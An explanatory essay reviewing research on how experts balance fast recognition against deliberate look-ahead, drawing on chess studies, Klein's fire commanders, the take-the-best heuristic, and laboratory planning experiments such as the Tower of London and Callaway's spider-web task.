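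*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' results in five-minute blitz tournaments with their overall ratings. Burns reasoned that the two should correlate highly if fast processes such as recognition account for much of the variation in chess skill. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings, although players had less than 5% of the normal time.

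It is tempting to read this as showing that recognition makes up 81% of chess skill and search the remaining 19%. But 81% is the square of a correlation of 0.9, and a correlation shows whether the same people come out ahead in both kinds of chess. It doesn't show how much worse everyone plays. Suppose that a player's strength in slow games is the sum of what she gains from recognition and what she gains from calculation, and that better players are better at both:

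| Player | From recognition | From calculation | Strength in slow games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| Beth | 1,100 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Carol | 1,200 | 1,000 | 2,200 |

If fast play removed all of these players' calculation, their strengths would fall to 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200, which correlate perfectly with their strengths in slow games. Fast play would then account for 100% of the variation in slow play, even though calculation was responsible for two-thirds of the difference between any two of the players.

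In this example, the gap between neighbouring players shrinks from 300 points to 100, so the weaker player would win more often in blitz. Burns predicted such an effect and expected it to be smaller among stronger players. His tournaments also supported that prediction, so his data contain evidence for search as well as recognition.

The argument from blitz also assumes that players don't calculate in it. In *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016), Chang and Lane found that players make time to calculate by playing most moves quickly and saving their time for the important ones. Five minutes for 38 moves is about eight seconds each, but a player who makes 30 moves in three seconds each has 26 seconds for each of the other eight, which is enough to check a few lines. Chang and Lane also found that stronger players calculated more, and more accurately. Kasparov may have divided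 his time in the same way, since he could spend longer on the boards that needed it.

### What extra time adds

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared games that the same 23 grandmasters had played at different speeds. The fast games came from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, where the players also competed blindfold, without sight of the board. Chabris and Hearst used a chess program to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice. Gobet gives their results:

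| Kind of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, blindfold | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst called the difference between classical and rapid games substantial, and took it as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. In rapid games, the grandmasters had less than a sixth of the time but blundered only 36.5% more often. That is under two extra blunders per 1,000 moves, or one every 14 games if a player makes 38 moves per game. Gobet drew nearly the opposite conclusion from these figures, arguing that the blunder rate of someone who relied mainly on search would have risen far more.

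Losing most of her thinking time reduces a player's search depth less than that argument implies. The number of positions multiplies with every move of depth, so the last move or two take up most of the effort. If she considers three or four options at each point, searching one-sixth as many positions shortens her search by only about one and a half individual moves. A player who depended heavily on look-ahead could therefore lose five-sixths of her time and still see most tactics.

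Gobet's other objections are stronger. Counting blunders catches only gross mistakes, while top players probably lose more games through small errors that add up. A few players may have made most of the blunders, and one blunder may make another more likely, so the usual test of statistical significance isn't reliable. Without blunder rates for weaker players, it is hard to say whether 1.83 extra blunders per 1,000 moves is a lot. The Monaco games show that even the world's best players benefit from time to think, but the games can't show how much of a grandmaster's strength comes from look-ahead.

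Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, used a computer to rate the first move each player mentioned in a position and the move the same player chose after up to five minutes of thought. Stronger players had better first moves, but players at every level tended to improve on their first idea, at least in complex positions. The comparison probably understates the value of thinking, because players usually assess a position before they mention any move, and their first suggestion may already depend on some calculation.

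How much thinking helps depends on the position. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues picked two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times in online games. In one, Stockfish chose the same move after a very shallow search as after a deep one. In the other, the deep search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The games ranged from one minute per player to 15 minutes with ten seconds added per move.

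Players with more time found better moves in the position where look-ahead changed Stockfish's choice, but not in the one where it made no difference. The benefit levelled off once players had a moderate amount of time. Weaker players improved the most, since stronger ones found quite good moves even in the fastest games. These are only two positions, and players chose their own time limits, so the people in the slow games may have differed from those in the fast ones.

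The limits of recognition seem clearest in tactical positions. According to *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. One overlooked reply can ruin a combination, while a sound general plan can still work if some moves are imprecise. Collins reports in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that the share of available moves that are blunders can predict mistakes better than a player's skill or remaining time.

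Good players therefore need to know when to search. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane et al., 2025) examined over 12 million games and found that people thought longer in positions where a deep search would improve their choice. Stronger players matched their time to the position more closely. Nobody can know the exact value of a search before doing it, so players presumably rely on signs that a position is dangerous or promising, which is another kind of recognition. Occasionally they decide that a move deserves enormous effort, as when Hikaru Nakamura thought about one move for nearly 68 minutes at the 2026 Candidates Tournament (*Science of Chess*).

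### Learning to plan in a simpler game

Chess is too complicated for researchers to predict a person's moves accurately, which makes it hard to tell whether players look further ahead as they improve. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so nobody can memorise them all.

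The team wrote a program that plays like a person. It scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. It then searches by extending the sequence of moves that looks best and dropping moves that look poor. It also skips features at random, because people overlook things. The team fitted the program's settings to each person's moves and used the results to estimate how far ahead the person planned, how often they overlooked something and how accurately they judged positions.

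The fitted program predicted 41% of people's moves in games it had not been fitted to. Its predictions were worse without search, and the squares it considered were similar to those players looked at. This is good evidence that people plan in the game, although a close match between a program and a person doesn't prove they use the same method.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. They gained an average of 90 Elo points, give or take 26, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The team attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' judgement of features got slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. The remaining 15 or so points of the gain had no identified cause. The players moved faster in later sessions, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the deeper planning.

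The pattern was similar among 1,000 people who had each played at least 100 games on a mobile app, except that their judgement of features improved as well. They had started with worse judgement than the people in the laboratory and had more room to improve. Van Opheusden and colleagues suspect that learning features accounts for more of a player's progress in chess, because many important chess features aren't obvious to a newcomer.

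In another experiment, the researchers controlled how long people could plan by giving 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, with the limit chosen at random for each game. With more time, players planned further ahead but played no better, which complicates the link between planning and strength. The program's settings suggested that players overlooked more features at the longest limit, which may have cancelled the benefit of planning.

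The estimates of depth also depend on which patterns the program includes. A person who recognises a winning arrangement two moves before it is complete may play the same move as someone who worked it out. If the program lacks that pattern, it will count the person's recognition as look-ahead. The team found the same results with several other versions of the program, but acknowledged that they can't rule out patterns they haven't thought of.

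In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the features that the program uses to judge positions. The researchers suggest that better recognition lets people evaluate each position faster, so they can examine more positions in the same time. If so, practice improves look-ahead partly by improving recognition, and the two sides of the old dispute were measuring parts of the same process.

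### A few dozen positions against billions

Human chess players examine very few positions. *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess* reports Pertti Saariluoma's finding that, in tactical problems, masters rated about 2200 considered 52 positions on average, while international masters and grandmasters considered 23. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, which is 360 million times as many as Kasparov if he examined 100 in that time. Yet Deep Blue won their six-game match by only one point.

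Engines with better judgement need less search. In the matches DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish but still far more than a person can.

A search of a few dozen positions can be useful if recognition chooses them well. A player who considers three candidate moves, three replies to each and three answers to each reply will examine 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions. With 30 legal moves at every point, a complete search to the same depth would examine 27,930. The saving comes entirely from knowing which moves to ignore, and if the winning move isn't among her three candidates, she won't find it however carefully she examines the others.

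She also needs recognition after the first move, to choose replies and judge the final positions. Gobet points out that Chase and Simon had always meant recognition to work this way, at every step of a search. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* describes SEARCH, a program he built on this idea. When the program had 150,000 chunks, enough to approximate a grandmaster, templates suggested 62% of the moves it considered during look-ahead, chunks suggested 23%, and general rules supplied the other 15%. These figures come from a simulation, so they illustrate the theory and don't measure what grandmasters do.

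The same program may explain why some studies find that experts search more and others find that they search less. A player who knows more patterns can follow a line further, because moves come to mind automatically, but she can also stop sooner, because she can already tell who is winning. The program's average search depth still grew with skill. Saariluoma's grandmasters may have examined fewer positions because they recognised the solutions to his problems early.

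The human evidence therefore agrees with the chess network results on heuristics and search. None of these studies found a strong player who never looks ahead, although Gobet cites experiments in which strong players chose the best move in under ten seconds with minimal search.

### From one game to another

Knowing chess patterns is of little use outside chess. In *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010) gave chess experts and novices visual search tasks, and the experts did better only on those related to chess. The scrambled boards had already suggested this, since masters lost most of their advantage when the same pieces were rearranged on the same board.

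Strong players tend to have somewhat better general abilities. A meta-analysis by Burgoyne, Sala and their co-authors (2016) found an average correlation of 0.24 between chess skill and general cognitive abilities, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. This doesn't show that chess improves those abilities. Chang and Lane found that, among 77 adult players, general reasoning ability helped predict chess ratings even after accounting for practice, which suggests that at least some of the influence runs from reasoning ability to chess skill.

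Fischer random chess is a closer test of transfer, because memorised openings are useless in it but most tactics still work. Wesley So and Hikaru Nakamura, both among the best in the world at ordinary chess, won its world championships in 2019 and 2022 respectively. The rating of DeepMind's smallest chess network fell by over 500 points in Fischer random. We can't conclude that people adapt better, because a championship only ranks players against each other, and all of them may play worse than they do in ordinary chess.

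Success in two different games is also hard to interpret. Yoshiharu Habu, who once held all seven major shogi titles, reached a chess rating of about 2400, close to grandmaster level. Shogi may have given him habits of calculation that he could use in chess, or he may have had the ability and patience to become very good at both.

The four-in-a-row experiments give a better clue about which skills carry over to a new game. In their first session, people already planned about five individual moves ahead by the team's estimate, and the laboratory players already judged features about as well as they would later. They may have borrowed that judgement from tic-tac-toe and similar games. They could imagine a move and the opponent's reply as soon as they knew the rules.

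## Fast decisions by firefighters and by simple rules

A grandmaster may examine only a few moves, but she usually compares them before choosing. The psychologist Gary Klein expected fire commanders to weigh two options at a time, which seemed a bold guess because standard theories assumed that people compare many. His interviews suggested that commanders mostly consider one.

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 American fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 difficult incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 decision points, moments when a commander could have taken at least two different actions.

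At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. Commanders compared options at 18 points and had to invent a course of action at the other 11. They made 132 of the decisions in under a minute, not counting the time they spent assessing the situation.

### One option at a time

Klein and his co-authors called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. When a commander recognises a type of situation, he knows what to expect and a typical response comes to mind. If he has time, he imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he tries to adjust the plan, and he considers another option only if he can't make the first one work.

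In one case, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious, on the supports of a sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and realised this would endanger her and his crew. He also imagined attaching the harness from behind, but decided it would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawbacks. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind with one buckle. He ordered the belt less than a minute after he arrived.

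The belt was designed to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman slipped out of it. A crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander later realised he should have used a rope, which hadn't occurred to him. His look-ahead had ruled out two bad options but missed a flaw in the third, and a careful comparison of the three would still have left out the rope.

This commander did search, because he generated several options and tested them in turn, though he didn't compare them with one another. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called taking the first option that is good enough satisficing. If each option that comes to mind has a chance *p* of being good enough, a commander needs to consider 1/*p* options on average, which is 1.25 if *p* is 80% and ten if *p* is 10%. So experience can replace most of the search by making the first option more likely to be good enough.

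Recognition can't always replace look-ahead. Another commander had to free an unconscious driver from a crashed car. The standard method was to pry the car open with a hydraulic tool, but he noticed that the roof supports had broken and thought of pushing the roof aside and lifting the man out. He imagined the whole rescue at least twice before ordering it, including how to turn the victim and support his back, but didn't compare it with other plans. In most of the 127 cases, however, the officers reported acting as soon as they recognised the situation, and remembered no look-ahead.

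Recognition also helped when a fire didn't behave as expected. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire, but it had little effect. The house was also getting very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. Klein and colleagues think he reacted to the mismatch between what he expected and what he observed. He could act without finding the cause because leaving is a good response to many kinds of danger.

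### Can we trust the interviews?

The officers described their thoughts from memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. Like de Groot's chess players, they could also report only the thoughts they had noticed. The interviewers guarded against confirmation bias by looking for deliberation first, but the officers insisted that they hadn't considered alternatives.

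The 81% figure also depends on what counts as a decision. When an officer could think of no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, or suggested an alternative themselves, and then counted the moment as a decision point. If, for example, 60 of the 127 recognised cases were left out for this reason, the share would fall to 70%. The team did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions the same way, and it offered the model as a hypothesis.

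Better evidence comes from *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015), which used head-mounted cameras to record 23 British commanders at 33 incidents. The study classified what the commanders did as assessing the situation, planning or acting. In 27 of the incidents, the commander went from assessing the situation to acting without any visible planning in between. On average, the study recorded about 17 periods of action per incident and fewer than six of planning.

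These results support Klein's claim that commanders seldom compare options. They give weaker support to the claim that commanders imagine how an option would play out, since Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found few signs that commanders anticipated how an incident would develop. But a camera can't record silent imagination, and the commanders may not have mentioned all of it when they watched the footage up to a day later.

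Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found no relationship between commanders' experience and how often they skipped planning. We would expect one if experience is what lets commanders skip it, but nearly all of them went straight to action so often that there was little variation to explain. Neither study measured whether the decisions were good. The studies show that experienced people can command a fire while comparing very few options, but not that comparing more would have been worse.

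### The take-the-best rule

Simple rules are easier to score than firefighters' decisions. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) studied questions such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Their take-the-best rule checks one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a cue favours one city, the rule picks that city without using the remaining cues.

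The reliability of a cue, which they call its validity, is the share of correct answers it gives when only one of the two cities has the feature. For example, if one city has a football team in the top division and the other doesn't, the city with the team is larger 87% of the time. Here is the rule applied to Hamburg and Cologne:

| Cue, in order | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
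| Has been an exposition site | 91% | yes | yes |
| Has a top-division football team | 87% | yes | yes |
| Is on the Intercity rail line | 78% | yes | yes |
| Is a state capital | 77% | yes | no |

The first three cues are tied, so the fourth decides, and the rule correctly picks Hamburg. The next cue, a one-letter code on car number plates, favours Cologne, but the rule has already stopped. The full list has nine cues, and the top one, being the national capital, matters only for Berlin. Someone who weighted all nine equally would find five that count for each city and have to guess.

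Take-the-best can also be wrong. Essen and Nuremberg have both been exposition sites, but only Nuremberg had a top football team, so the rule picks Nuremberg as the larger city, although Essen had about 130,000 more people.

Take-the-best does compare two options, but on a single point, and the question supplies both options, whereas the commander on the overpass had to think of his own. The rule therefore shows how little information a choice may need, but not how to come up with good options.

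If a person has heard of only one of the two cities, the rule picks that one without looking at other cues. In a pilot study of 26 Chicago students, the cities they recognised were larger than the ones they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose someone recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them. About half of all pairs will contain exactly one city she recognises, and she will guess on the rest, so her expected score is

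0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else about them will score only 50%, because recognition no longer tells her anything.

### Fitting and predicting

Gigerenzer and Goldstein used simulated people with different amounts of knowledge to compare take-the-best with five methods that combine all the available cues. One was multiple regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds up the results. Take-the-best matched or beat all five. But the researchers had calculated the cue validities from the same 83 cities they used for the test, so the results didn't show how well any method would predict new cases.

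In 1999, Jean Czerlinski joined Gigerenzer and Goldstein in a stricter test. They used 20 datasets, on subjects ranging from house prices and school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. They fitted each method to half of the cases in a dataset, then used it to compare pairs from the other half. The table gives the average share of correct answers:

| Method | Cues used | Fitting known cases | Predicting new cases |
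|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting all cues equally | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit known cases best, but its score fell nine points on new ones, leaving it three points behind take-the-best. That gap is modest, but take-the-best used less than a third as much information.

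### Why ignoring information can help

A method's prediction error has two parts that depend on the method. Bias is how far its estimates are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another. The expected squared error is

bias<sup>2</sup> + variance,

plus random noise that no method can predict.

Suppose a garage adds £2,000 to the price of a house. Someone who doesn't know this estimates it by averaging the price gap across pairs of similar houses, one with a garage and one without. Other differences between the houses give the gap a standard deviation of £10,000. In thousands of pounds, her average from *n* pairs has no bias and a variance of 100/*n*. If she ignores garages, she in effect estimates their value as zero, which has no variance but a bias of 2, so her squared error is 4.

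With ten pairs, the expected squared error of her average is 10, so she would do better to ignore garages. With 100 pairs it is 1, and she should use the average. The two methods are equally good at 25 pairs.

Regression has this problem with every cue. It also has to allow for overlap between cues. If most cities with a university also have a rail link, a small sample gives little indication of which cue deserves more weight, and the weights can change a lot between samples. Take-the-best needs only the direction and order of the cues, which tend to be more stable. It has more bias because it ignores the later cues, but with little data, its lower variance can outweigh the added bias.

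Ignoring the later cues sometimes makes no difference to the answer. If the right weights for four cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues can never outweigh an earlier one, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1. Take-the-best then gives the same answers as the weighted sum whenever the cues differ. If the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 3, two later cues can together outweigh the first, and take-the-best will then give a different answer from the weighted sum.

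### Who puts the cues in order?

Someone has to work out the order of the cues before anyone can use take-the-best. The psychologists Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson pointed out that the 83 cities form 3,403 pairs, so checking nine cues for each pair takes 30,627 comparisons. Take-the-best seems to need little computation partly because this work happens earlier, which makes it a small-scale example of amortised computation.

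A rough order of cues may be good enough, and people can also learn one from others. In the test on 20 datasets, looking up cues in random order was only six points less accurate than take-the-best. But using a random order still required knowing whether each cue indicated a higher or lower value, and researchers had already chosen a handful of relevant facts from the countless facts about a city or a house.

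Using a simple rule also requires choosing one. Take-the-best suits problems in which a few cues matter much more than the rest, while counting suits problems in which many cues matter about equally. A person facing an unfamiliar problem may not know which type it is. Trying several rules on past cases and keeping the best one is a search, so a mind with many simple rules needs either that search or another heuristic for choosing among them.

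Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised a deeper objection in 2018. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a belief about what is likely, called a prior, and revises it as data arrive. A stronger prior takes more data to change. Parpart and her colleagues proved that Bayesian inference turns into take-the-best or counting, depending on the kind of prior, as the prior becomes infinitely strong. Ordinary regression is the opposite limit, with no prior.

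The garage example works in a similar way. Ignoring garages is like being certain beforehand that they add nothing, while using the raw average is like having no prior belief. With ten pairs of houses, multiplying the average by 2/7 does better than either. The expected squared error is then

(5/7)<sup>2</sup> × 4 + (2/7)<sup>2</sup> × 10 ≈ 2.9,

compared with 4 for ignoring garages and 10 for the raw average. Parpart and her colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where priors of intermediate strength predicted better than the heuristics or ordinary regression.

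So simple rules succeed because they build in strong assumptions that are often roughly right, not because ignoring information is itself an advantage. A method that gives weak evidence a little weight can do better, but it needs more computation, so a person in a hurry may still be wise to use the simple rule. When the assumptions are wrong, a person following the rule can't detect this from the cues it ignores.

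### When to trust intuition

Klein's studies helped to start a field called naturalistic decision making, which examines how people decide in real settings. Klein (2008) emphasises that experience lets people categorise situations rapidly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors that intuition causes. In 2009 he and Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, in which they looked for points of disagreement and found few.

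Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice with good feedback. The environment can still be uncertain, as in poker, which involves a lot of luck but where good play improves a player's chances. By contrast, they thought long-term political events and individual share prices were too unpredictable for anyone to develop real skill at forecasting them. They also warned that people can feel confident in their intuitions when neither condition holds.

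Firefighting often meets both conditions. At a fire in a plastics factory, the commander expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were reaching the source. When it didn't, he knew the fire was further inside. Feedback on other decisions is poorer, since a commander who evacuates a building may never learn whether his crew could have stayed. Practice is also becoming scarcer in Britain, where Cohen-Hatton and colleagues noted that the number of incidents was falling.

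In one of Klein's cases, firefighters lacked the experience to decide quickly. On a bitterly cold day, a tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and produced a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The local crews had never seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third just planning, and one commander recalled that "our heads were like stone". The fire took a week to contain.

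| How commanders decided | Pumping station | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Invented a course of action | 4 | 7 |

Commanders made 45% of their decisions by recognition at the pumping station, compared with 87% elsewhere. They also had more time at the pumping station and discussed most of their choices in groups, which may explain some of the difference. They succeeded largely by bringing in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see immediately what was needed. The problem was unfamiliar to the local commanders, but a person or system with wider experience could have solved it by recognition.

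A very large collection of heuristics might therefore go further, because fewer problems would be unfamiliar. But when a problem is new to everyone, nobody has had feedback on it. Heuristics from other problems may still help. In the house with the basement fire, the rule "leave if you don't understand what is happening" saved the crew without putting out the fire.

Simple formulas are limited in a somewhat different way, because someone has to find useful cues in past cases and check that they continue to work. Kahneman and Klein noted that statistical rules often beat human judgement in environments with weak regularities because the rules apply weak cues consistently.

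### People who aren't concentrating

Sarah Constantin (2019) makes a much stronger claim about the limits of fast thinking in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. Published samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, looked normal to her when she skimmed them, but she found obvious contradictions when she concentrated. One sample described unicorns as having a distinctive single horn and then as having four. In another, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk.

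Constantin concludes that GPT-2 could already pass for human with readers who weren't paying close attention, and that a lot of human speech comes from similar shallow associations. She has interviewed many job applicants who seemed bright but couldn't solve a simple maths problem, and has taught schoolteachers who were witty and engaging but very bad at formal reasoning. In her view, people can seem intelligent in conversation without being able to reason.

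Her observation about skimming is believable, but a 1981 experiment is better evidence for it. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered two, failing to use their knowledge that the ark was Noah's.

Constantin's own evidence is much weaker. She knew a machine had written the samples, and OpenAI had selected them. She didn't count how many errors readers missed, or test whether skimmers miss as many in human writing. She lost concentration on a sample about video games, which don't interest her, so lack of interest or knowledge may explain part of what she missed. Several commenters on the essay said they could usually judge intelligence from conversation. Constantin accepted that she had probably overestimated how universal her experience was, and suggested that others might ask more probing questions.

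Even if she is right about skimming, a skimmer who misses a contradiction may still be able to solve an unfamiliar problem, since skimmers usually aren't trying to solve anything. People can also concentrate without searching. A reader can notice that morning doesn't turn to dusk by connecting two facts, without comparing alternatives. Klein's commanders were presumably concentrating hard when they watched the colour of smoke or felt whether a roof had gone soft, but they seldom reported considering a second option.

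## How people plan when a problem is new

The crews at the pumping station took three days to work out what to do, but other new problems take minutes. In both cases, people have no habit that applies, or the one they have is wrong, so they have to plan before they act.

Some patients with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, act on habit alone. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects were in front of them. Such a patient may start dealing from a pack of cards although nobody has asked him to, because he can't hold back a familiar response even when it serves no purpose. Deliberate thought has to at least hold back such responses before any planning can start.

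### The Tower of London

In 1982 the British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice introduced a puzzle that requires both restraint and look-ahead. The Tower of London has three coloured balls and three pegs of different heights. The player moves one ball at a time, always from the top of a peg, and tries to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible. Here is a small example:

| | Left peg (holds three) | Middle peg (holds two) | Right peg (holds one) |
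|---|---|---|---|
| Start | red, with blue on top | empty | green |
| Target | blue, with red on top | empty | green |

The player has to start by moving green to the middle peg, even though green is already in its goal position and leaving it there seems sensible. If green stays, the puzzle has no solution, because blue can go only to the middle peg, red can only follow it there, and blue is then stuck underneath. After green moves to the middle, blue goes to the right peg, red goes on top of green, blue and then red return to the left peg, and green goes back to the right. Six moves is the minimum, because each ball has to leave its peg and come back.

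From the starting position there are 1,009 legal sequences of six moves. Only two of them reach the target, and both begin by moving green. A person can avoid most of this search by reasoning about what the solution requires. Blue has to end up under red, so both must leave the left peg, and blue must be free to return first. That is impossible while green occupies the right peg, so green has to move.

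Shallice found that people with damage towards the front of the brain did worse on the puzzle. But a low score doesn't show whether a player failed to look ahead, lost track of the moves she had imagined, or couldn't bring herself to move a ball that was already in place.

### Patients who couldn't run errands

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, studied three patients with head injuries affecting the front of the frontal lobes. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal-lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with two tests in which they had to organise several fairly simple tasks for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes.

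One test took place in a shopping street near a London hospital. The patients had to buy things such as a brown loaf and collect the information they needed to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. The other test gave them six open-ended tasks and too little time to finish them all, so they had to keep switching between tasks. The patients typically spent too long on individual tasks.

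Intelligence tests contain unfamiliar problems, so these patients could presumably still work out some answers they had never learned. But during a test, an examiner sets each problem and tells the patient when to move on, while in a shopping street patients have to decide for themselves what to do next and when. This suggests that organising several goals depends on an ability that ordinary tests hardly measure.

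Three patients are too few to establish that this is a separate ability, and head injuries rarely damage one brain function alone. The open-ended tests may also be harder, so that they pick up damage too mild to affect results on the ordinary tests. Finding people with the opposite problem, who can run errands but fail the ordinary tests, would make a separate ability more likely.

Even if the ability is separate, it may not be search. Shallice and Burgess ruled out memory and motivation as explanations, and argued that the patients couldn't revive an earlier intention after a delay when nothing around them prompted it. Someone might compare several ways of dividing up 15 minutes, sensibly decide to spend three on the first task, and then fail to stop. Because the search itself succeeded, a timer might help this person more than a better plan.

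### Dropping a branch after a loss

Healthy people also have trouble with long plans. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how 46 volunteers coped. The volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen, choosing at each box between two keys that led to different boxes. Every move won or lost them a fixed sum. After learning the layout, they started from a random box and tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves, which meant choosing among up to 256 sequences.

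Some moves won or lost 20 pence, and some won 140. Others had a large loss, which was 70 pence for one group, 100 for the second and 140 for the third. People in the third group could safely ignore the moves that came after a large loss, because there was always an equally good sequence without one. In the other two groups, ignoring those moves cost people money.

The researchers compared the volunteers' choices with those of several programs. A program that examined every sequence to the end matched 77% of the choices, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so people were clearly looking ahead. Programs that sometimes stopped early did better, especially if they stopped more often after a large loss. The best program matched 91%. By its estimates, 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop thinking about a sequence at a large loss than elsewhere.

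To see what this does to a choice, suppose a path loses 70 pence and then gains 140. It is worth 70 pence. If *s* is the chance that someone stops thinking at the loss, she will on average value the path at

−70 + (1 − *s*) × 140.

If *s* is 60%, this comes to −14 pence, and she will turn down a profitable path for one that breaks even.

The tendency to stop at losses was about as strong in the groups that lost money by it as in the group that didn't, so Huys and colleagues consider it a reflex. Including it improved the predictions even after the researchers allowed for a simpler explanation, that people just dislike losses. People did give a large loss about 1.4 times the weight of an equal gain.

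Past rewards also interfered with planning. One move lost 20 pence but led to a box from which people could go on to win 140 pence. They correctly took it 90% of the time when they had further moves left. On their last move, they still took it about 40% of the time, although the other key would have won them 20 pence. The box had usually been a good place to go, and that attracted them even when they could see that the sequence was about to end.

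### Choosing what to look at

Key presses are indirect evidence of what someone has considered. Frederick Callaway, a psychologist at Princeton University, and six co-authors made people's planning visible in experiments published in 2022. Players guided a cartoon spider through a web with gains and losses hidden at 16 points. Clicking a point revealed its value but took three seconds. When players had seen enough, they chose a route of three moves. There were only eight routes, but over 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks.

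In the first experiment, 95 people spent 81.5% of their clicks on a route that looked at least as good as any other so far. Random clicking would have done this 51.7% of the time. The participants earned 4.9 points more per round than random clickers, and only 0.9 points less than the best possible strategy would have with the same number of clicks.

People also changed what they inspected to suit the problem. In a second experiment, with 298 people, the large values could be at the start of a path, at the end or anywhere along it. When the large values were at the start, people tended to sample the first step of several paths. When the large values were at the end, people continued down one path even if its first step was a small loss. In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere, and those who knew the largest values were at the end were most likely to look there first.

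People still preferred to work forwards. When the values were spread evenly, 92.4% of their clicks followed from a point they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% under the ideal strategy, although this made their performance only slightly worse.

These players adapted well, while Huys's volunteers kept pruning even when it cost them money. One possible reason is that the web stayed on the screen with every value the players had uncovered, so they had much less to remember. They also knew how likely each value was and had many rounds of practice. The experiments therefore show that people can direct a small search well under favourable conditions, but people probably do it less well in their heads.

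Calculating the ideal order of clicks takes far more computation than choosing a route, so people can't have worked it out each time. Callaway and his co-authors don't know how people come so close to that order. Presumably people use heuristics to decide what to think about next, some of them learned during practice.

### A new grid every time

In both the box and spider experiments, people faced the same layout repeatedly. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 different grids on their phones. Players had 60 seconds on each grid to trace a path through all the gems without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem could solve 30 of the grids but led to a dead end on the other 60. On those, players had to think between two and eight gems ahead.

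The team wrote eight programs that differed only in how many gems ahead they planned. They compared these with the 65 people who had tried at least 80 grids, using the number of gems each person collected before first turning back. On grids that required planning five gems ahead, the five-gem program matched people's first attempts more often than any other program did. At all eight depths, the best match was the program that planned as far ahead as the grid required, although nobody told the players how far that was.

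Eluchans and colleagues couldn't tell whether the players judged the difficulty from a quick look at the grid or tried a short plan first and extended it until they found one that seemed to work. Their result was less clear when they allowed for random moves, because a program that always planned eight gems ahead then fitted about as well as one that adjusted its depth. People's moves also looked more random on the grids that needed deeper plans.

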